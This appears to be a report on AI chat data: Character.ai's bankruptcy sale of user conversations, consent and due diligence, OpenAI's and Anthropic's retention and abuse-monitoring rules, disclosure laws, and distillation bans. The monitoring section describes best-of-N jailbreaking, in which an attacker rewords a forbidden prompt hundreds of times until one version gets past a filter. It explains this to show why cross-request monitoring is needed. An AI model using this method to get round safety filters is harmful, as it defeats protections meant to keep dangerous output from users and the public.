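Character.ai users talk to chatbots that play invented or famous characters, and some treat them as friends or partners. The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It was facing government investigations, and lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children to suicide and self-harm.

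Character.ai's auction ended in early December with two winning buyers. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for some legal claims and a permanent licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. The licence is non-exclusive, so others can use the same technology. A company called Smirks and Pangs won the business itself, including the app, brand, AI models and adult users' accounts.

The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports the cash part of that second deal as $24.7 million and puts the number of accounts at 21 million. Character.ai, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the whole bid at over $32 million, including non-cash items. The cash comes to about $1.18 per account, though it also pays for everything else in the deal. The investment fund Octave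 Fund I owns the buyer and set it up in November, according to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for handling users' data. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract Character.ai filed on 5 November contained none of the nine.

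Smirks and Pangs signed a fuller version on 16 November, when its offer was still $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes Character.ai's statements in that version about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with the attorneys general. These statements expire when the sale closes, and the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for the period after that.

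The buyer also wanted the judge's order to let users' chats and account data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", free the buyer from liability for conversations before the sale, and impose no duties that the buyer had not accepted. If the judge agreed to all this, the states would find it hard to add their conditions later through the same court.

The sale hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026. As of 6 December the court had not ruled, so the terms could still change. Character.ai expected to complete both deals around 31 December. A third company, Immersive Holdings, would take over the platform if Smirks and Pangs dropped out.

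### Whether a transfer clause is permission

Many privacy policies say that the company may transfer users' data if it merges, sells its business or goes bankrupt. A seller's lawyers can argue that such a policy permits the sale, because the company disclosed the possibility and section 363 expressly allows a sale that is consistent with the policy. A judge who accepts this argument doesn't have to find that each user agreed to the particular buyer, and the law doesn't require an ombudsman.

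Character.ai denies that the transfer is "a sale of user data to a data buyer" and says the chats are moving so that users can keep their accounts, characters and histories. Spirit's staff, by contrast, gained nothing when Google received their emails. Someone who has talked to the same character for two years may be much more upset to lose the conversations than to learn that the app has a new owner. Requiring everyone's consent first would cut off users who don't read their email.

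The opposing argument is based on what users understood. A merger clause doesn't specify who might buy their chats or for what purpose, and the product may have told them something different. When Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation of Meta and Character.ai in August 2025, he alleged that their chatbots claimed to keep conversations confidential, while the terms of service showed that the companies logged and used them. If a chatbot told a user that nobody else would see their conversation, a general clause in a policy is a weak reason to disregard that assurance.

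A privacy policy clause that allows a company to transfer chats to a new owner doesn't necessarily allow that owner to train other models on them or sell copies. If the old policy limited those uses, a buyer that inherits the permission should inherit the limits too. For users in Europe, the buyer also needs its own legal basis for processing their data, which an American bankruptcy judge can't supply.

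As the Toysmart settlement suggests, a transfer clause should be enough for a new owner to keep running a service under its existing promises, but the owner should ask users for consent again before using old chats for anything else. Smirks and Pangs says it is committed to Character.ai's safety and privacy standards. If so, it would lose little by having those standards written into the court's order, which would make them enforceable.

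Buyers may object that open-ended duties invite lawsuits and lower the price, which hurts creditors and could leave the app without a buyer. This is a good reason to write the duties precisely. Character.ai could also give every adult user 30 days' notice and a chance to delete or download their chats before the transfer. If 5% of these users deleted everything and the cash price fell in proportion, the creditors would lose about $1.2 million.

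### What a buyer should check

A buyer has to investigate conversation records before it pays, especially in a bankruptcy. Spirit sold its records "as is". It guaranteed only that it owned them and had the authority to sell them, and both guarantees ended at closing. Unless there was fraud, a buyer that found a problem later would have little to claim and might have no one to claim it from.

The price of conversation records can be a small part of what a developer risks by buying them. Suppose a developer pays $10 million for records and uses them in a training run that costs $300 million. If there is a 5% chance that a regulator will order the developer to delete the model, the expected loss from deletion is $15 million, which is more than the records cost.

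The buyer should first establish where the records came from. The seller should be able to name the product that collected each batch, the dates, the users' countries and the settings in force. The buyer can then pick a few hundred records at random and ask the seller to trace each one back to a sign-up screen or an employment contract. A broker that cannot name the product may be selling chats collected by a browser extension. A buyer of work records also has to look for material that belongs to the seller's clients.

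The buyer should next check what users were promised. It needs every version of the privacy policy, terms, help pages and notices, and should match each conversation to the version that applied when the person wrote it. For a chatbot, the buyer should also ask the bot whether chats are private and search old conversations for its answers to that question. If two promises conflict, following the stricter one is safer.

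Checks for minors' data should use the person's age when they wrote each message. Character.ai says it will not transfer accounts of users under 18 or their associated data. But someone who turned 18 in November 2026 may have an adult account that contains conversations from when they were 15. The buyer should ask the seller to remove those conversations too, and to say who will delete the accounts that are not transferred.

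The seller should apply all opt-outs and deletion requests received up to the day of the transfer before it cuts the link between conversations and accounts. If the seller is closing down, people also need a new address for their requests, and the buyer should keep the account codes long enough to honour those requests.

Contracts should limit how both the buyer and the seller pass records on to others. A buyer should tell people which other companies receive the records and make each of them accept the same restrictions. It also needs to know what the seller has kept or sold elsewhere. Under the August contract, Spirit could still sell a list of its customers and their yearly spending to hotel and travel companies. Someone with both that list and Spirit's booking records might be able to match them, even if each looked harmless by itself.

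Finally, the buyer should ask which models have already trained on the data, and whether the sale includes them. Smirks and Pangs is buying Character.ai's models as well as its chats. If Character.ai trained those models on teenagers' conversations, excluding the teenagers' accounts from the sale will not remove what the models learned. The same applies to Disney if its licence covers any of those models, even though it is not buying any user accounts. A careful buyer would ask for a list of each model's training data, run memorisation tests before the sale closes, and refuse any model whose training history the seller can't explain.

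## How data terms shape control over model development

A company that buys a chatbot business can demand its training records as a condition of the sale. Users, regulators and competitors usually can't, so what they can find out depends largely on the terms under which the developer holds people's conversations. Those terms also limit what the developer can learn about misuse of its models and what customers may build with them.

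### Catching misuse without keeping the prompts

Zero data retention protects a bank's or law firm's data from theft and court orders as well as from use in training. But it also leaves the provider with no stored conversations to examine if someone uses the model to plan an attack, perhaps with a customer's stolen password.

Providers can still check each request as it arrives, but some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt. If each version has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 300 does is about 95% (1 − 0.99^300). A filter with no record of earlier requests can't detect that the 300th is a rewording of the first.

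A simple count of blocked requests would expose a clumsy attacker without storing any text, but not someone who uses many accounts or whose questions look innocent individually. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze describes a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

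On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for businesses that had zero data retention. Many of those businesses declined to use Fable 5, the first of these models on general release, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The rule also prevented some outside scrutiny of the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the questions.

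OpenAI took the opposite course in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across requests stored on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. Anthropic then announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and offered eligible customers zero retention until it was ready. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called this a reversal.

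The rules in November 2026 were less simple than either announcement. The table draws on OpenAI's guide for developers and Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

| | OpenAI's API | Anthropic's most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Usual retention | Up to 30 days, for abuse monitoring | At least 30 days |
| Zero retention | With OpenAI's approval | Temporarily, for eligible customers' internal business applications |
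| Storage under the customer's control | Required for zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Being introduced in phases |
| Provider's power to change this | Can withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers, with written notice | Can change or withdraw the temporary arrangement |

OpenAI's August announcement promised that staff would not see a customer's content even when the system flagged it, but OpenAI can withdraw zero retention. Under the developer guide, it can move a customer to a setting that lets staff read flagged content if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, whatever the setting. Both exceptions are defensible, but a law firm that promises its clients zero retention should tell them about both.

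Neither system is available to consumers. OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't cover personal ChatGPT plans, including paid ones. Anthropic's June rule changed nothing for personal accounts because the company was already storing their chats.

### Keeping safety data out of capability training

A log kept to catch attackers contains the same text that a research team might want for training. Anthropic states in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it has never trained on business data without explicit permission "and never will". OpenAI's developer guide lists several kinds of API request and marks all of them as not used for training. The separation between monitoring and training is weaker for consumers, whose flagged chats Anthropic may use in its safety research.

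Even if a developer never trains its next chatbot on flagged chats, those chats can still influence what the chatbot learns. The developer could train a classifier on them, then use the classifier to choose the chatbot's training examples or score its answers during training. This may be desirable if it makes the chatbot better at refusing dangerous requests, but a promise to keep safety data out of training should state whether it covers this indirect use.

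Customers can't easily verify any of these promises. A business that stores its own logs can see when the provider's software read them, but not what the software did next. As *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out, software has to unlock data to scan it, so the company's systems can still read prompts that are hidden from its employees.

Remote attestation could close part of this gap. A computer's hardware signs a statement identifying the exact program it is running, and the customer's system releases the encryption key only if that program matches a version someone has inspected. If the inspected program can send out only an alert label, it can't copy prompts into a training set. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, argues that such methods give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and lists software updates and appeals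 among the difficulties. Each update produces a new program that someone has to inspect, and a customer who appeals an alert may have to reveal the text the system was built to hide.

When DeepLearning.AI compared the two systems in late summer 2026, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper that experts can use to judge its design, but only an audit or attestation could show that the running system follows that design.

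Customers who buy a model through a cloud company have a second company's data terms to check. In June, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, required customers who wanted certain models to instruct it to "retain and share data with model providers". Anthropic said on its help page that data retained through AWS stays in AWS. The two could be consistent if Anthropic's reviewers work inside Amazon's systems, but a customer would have to ask whether they do.

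### What developers have to publish

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. In the section on user data, developers state whether they trained on people's interactions with their AI models and whether they trained on data from their other products. A developer that answers yes describes the products in general terms and ticks boxes for text, images, video or audio.

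The Commission's form doesn't ask developers how many chats they used, when they collected them, whether users had to opt out, or what they removed. The Commission asks for much more detail about scraped web pages, including the collection dates and a list of the sites that supplied the most content. It says it varied the detail partly to protect trade secrets. But if a developer can safely reveal when it scraped the web, it is hard to see what secret it would lose by revealing when it collected chats.

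Some conversations can also fall outside the user-data section, which excludes data that users license under commercial agreements. OpenAI could therefore argue that the section doesn't cover prompts that businesses share in exchange for free tokens. Licensed data belongs in a separate section, which requires disclosing only whether such agreements exist and which kinds of data they cover.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. The office checks whether a developer has completed the form properly, but not whether a particular person's data was in the training set.

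Developers were slow to publish the required summaries of their training content. In January, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). By July, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each filed one, according to Maynard's comparison of the filings. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* also reported summaries from Anthropic and Mistral. The lab came across some of the summaries almost by accident. OpenAI had put its summary in a general help page about the AI Act.

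California's AB 2013 has required developers to post training-data documentation since 1 January 2026. The documentation must cover twelve kinds of information, including the sources of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed any of it, when it was collected and whether it contains personal information. There is no separate item for chats. The law sets no specific penalty, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. xAI sued to overturn it before it took effect. King and colleagues expected it to have little effect because it requires only a high-level summary and is hard to enforce.

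### What a user can learn from two summaries

OpenAI's California summary mentions users in the same phrase as the company's paid trainers and researchers, so Ruth couldn't tell how much of the data came from users like her. She could learn from the trade publication PYMNTS that OpenAI and Anthropic both describe user data as subject to an opt-out, so she would know to look for the setting.

She would learn even less from the data summary for Microsoft's Phi-4. Its layout resembles the EU form, but Blankvoort and colleagues found that it left out the questions about user data. The answer to whether the company had used public data was that Microsoft follows all relevant laws on personal information. The researchers gave the summary 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. The missing section doesn't show that Microsoft used no chats, since a developer that used none could simply tick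 the box saying so.

The other four summaries in that study got full marks for transparency about user data, apparently because their developers had no user data to describe. A developer could train on every user's chats and still get an A, because the grades measure how well it filled in the form.

The summaries would be far more useful to Ruth if they also gave the last day on which the developer removed opted-out chats from the training set. She could compare that date with the day she changed her setting and work out whether she had opted out in time.

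### Tracing one chat to a training run

No public summary could show what happened to a particular chat without endangering someone's privacy. If the company had kept the necessary records, an auditor with access to them could find out.

| Record | What it contains | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Permission history | Every version of the terms and consent screens; each user's choices, with times | What Ruth had allowed when she wrote the chat, and later |
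| Chat entry | A random code, the date, product and country, and any rating or safety flag | Which rule covers the chat |
| Dataset list | The codes of all chats in a training set, the permitted purpose, and the last check for opt-outs | Whether the chat belonged there |
| Training record | Datasets used, start and end dates, the starting model and the resulting one | Which models learned from the chat |
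| Withdrawal record | Each request, and the datasets and copies changed in response | Whether later models left the chat out |

Developers need to keep a permission history for each user, as Anthropic's 2025 policy change illustrates. Wheeler, writing for Open Terms Archive, which records changes in companies' terms, says the new policy took effect on 25 September. But because users could put off accepting it until 8 October, two people chatting on 1 October could have been under different rules. An outside archive is useful because the company can't edit it.

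A company can preserve permission records after cutting the link between chats and accounts by attaching the permission details to each coded chat before it destroys the list that matches codes to accounts. An auditor can then still confirm that users gave permission for every chat in the set, though nobody can look up a particular user's chats.

The company also has to show that it hasn't rewritten the records. Each new log entry can include a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so that altering an old entry would change every fingerprint after it. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to the auditor each day, the auditor can detect later changes to old entries.

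This doesn't prove that the entries were accurate, so the auditor should also run tests. It could open ordinary accounts, opt out, write chats containing unusual phrases and search the training sets for them. If chats from 5% of opted-out accounts were getting through, a test with 60 accounts would miss the problem about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). The auditor should also compare the training record with the storage system's log of files the training job opened, in case someone used a dataset without listing it.

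### Bans on training with a model's answers

The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allow the companies to train on many users' chats, but forbid customers to use their services to develop competing models. The companies mainly want to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is cheap compared with developing the stronger model. At OpenAI's August price of $20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $20,000, plus the cost of the prompts. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers. If rivals can copy expensive research at this price, companies have less reason to pay for it. Distillation also raises a safety concern, because a copy may gain the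 original's abilities without its safeguards, and the original developer can't monitor or withdraw it.

Critics reply that providers deny their customers a right they claim for themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic give users whatever rights they hold in the answers, but forbid using those answers to develop competing models, which is the use that would matter most to another developer. Both companies also trained on other people's writing from the web, often without asking. The providers can respond that the terms don't have to be symmetrical, since users receive a service and can usually opt out of training. This is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't address lock-in.

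Suppose a small company's staff spend two years correcting a chatbot's answers to customers. The corrected answers would be excellent data for training the company's own model, and much of their value comes from the staff's work. Whether the company is allowed to use them this way depends on what "competing" means in the provider's terms. A model that sorts incoming letters probably doesn't compete with ChatGPT, but a general support assistant might. The company might stay with its provider just to avoid the question.

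The bans also work better against careful customers than against determined rivals. They are contract terms, so they may not bind someone who downloads published chats without accepting those terms, and American copyright law doesn't protect text that has no human author. The EU form helps somewhat by requiring developers to name any model on the market that they used to generate training data. A developer that had distilled a rival's model would have to disclose this or file a false summary.

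Providers could keep most of the protection of a broad ban by forbidding only the mass collection of answers for imitation, while letting customers train on answers from their ordinary work. A provider that trains on a customer's chats has especially little reason to refuse this.

### Whether more users make better models

If users' data improves a model, and a better model attracts more users, the largest provider could pull further ahead. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, training on users' questions did make a model better at answering the kinds of questions they ask. But this keeps the largest provider ahead only if extra data remains useful even when a smaller rival already has plenty.

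Collecting more user data often adds little. For example, when a company estimates what share of users prefer short answers, it needs four times as many ratings to halve its margin of error, and a few thousand are enough for most decisions. More data helps more with rare faults, which a small provider may see too seldom to study.

Search engines provide the longest record. In 2024 the American judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that 13 months of its user data equalled more than 17 years of data at Microsoft's Bing. He concluded that this scale improved Google's results, especially for rare queries. But *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) found little evidence that search results became less accurate when search companies stored data for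 less time. Google also built a ranking model, RankEmbed, that gave better results than earlier ones with about a hundredth of their training data.

The effect is probably weaker for chatbots, which get most of their knowledge from text that rivals can also obtain. Anthropic built some of the leading models before it began training on consumers' chats by default. The effect should be largest in products like code editors, where users react constantly and each reaction is informative.

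### Sharing Google's search data

In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its data, including records of how people interact with search results and the data used to train RankEmbed. Google appealed. PPC Land reports that the European Commission went further in July 2026, issuing binding decisions that require Google to give rival search engines anonymised data on queries, clicks, rankings and views.

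The rare queries that rivals most need are also the ones most likely to identify someone. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches from some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. A common safeguard is to share only queries that many people have typed. This would allow "ibuprofen kidney disease" and exclude a query containing the name of Ruth's father. It would also exclude a search for a dialysis clinic open on Sunday evenings in one part of Dublin, which is the kind of query a small search engine answers badly.

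Google's first proposal for anonymising the data would have removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, according to the Commission. That would have protected both many people's privacy and Google's lead, so regulators can't accept the company's privacy arguments without checking them, or dismiss them. The eventual specification ran to 29 pages.

Forcing a chatbot provider to share its chats would be harder to justify than forcing a search engine to share its search data. Chats are longer than searches and harder to anonymise, and the benefit to competitors is less certain. A regulator could instead require the provider to let users move their own chats to a rival, or let customers train on their corrected answers. Either would help competitors without sending them the conversations of people who had not agreed to share them.

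### Trusts, bargaining, payment and donation

Individual users have little influence over any of these terms, so some scholars and campaigners propose giving them control as a group.

In a data trust, trustees manage people's data or data rights and have a legal duty to act in their interests. A trust could license chats for medical research, refuse to license them for advertising, and inspect the developer's records on users' behalf. No well-known trust yet does this for chatbot users. The closest working model is a cooperative such as MIDATA, founded in Switzerland in 2015, whose members store health data and decide which research projects may use it. A trust for chats would need money, and relying on licence fees would give it a reason to approve too many uses. The provider would still hold the original chats, so the trust would have little power unless the law or a contract required the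 provider to deal with the trust.

Bargaining already works for organised groups. More than 100 business customers helped Anthropic design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, including members of an association that represents the security chiefs of the largest American banks. They secured storage they controlled and reviews by their own staff. The flight attendants' union similarly won an independent check on Spirit's records. Ruth has no such association, and the banks' success didn't change her terms. A users' union would have to persuade many people to leave a chatbot together, and its leaders might accept weaker privacy in return for lower prices.

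Companies can pay people for their data, as the Neon app did when it paid by the minute for recorded calls. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018) argued that people should be paid for data because producing it is a form of work. For ordinary conversations, the sums would probably be small. If Reddit divided the $60 million a year it reportedly gets from Google among 100 million users, each would receive 60 cents a year. A higher price would attract people who invent chats for money, and would put the most pressure on those who can least afford to refuse. Users would also be paid for conversations about other people, such as a letter about a parent.

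Donated collections avoid most of these problems, because people contribute to them on purpose. For OpenAssistant, released in 2023, more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated over 161,000 messages in 35 languages, and anyone can train on the result. Small developers benefit most, since they have few users of their own. But contributors can't take back a public collection once others have downloaded it. They are also rarely typical. In a survey of OpenAssistant's contributors, nearly nine in ten were men.

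Donors also need a say in who receives the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from Chatbot Arena, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. Visitors who thought they were helping to compare models were mostly giving data to the companies that already had the most users. Organizers who collect data to widen competition should publish their data-sharing rules and give every developer access on the same terms.
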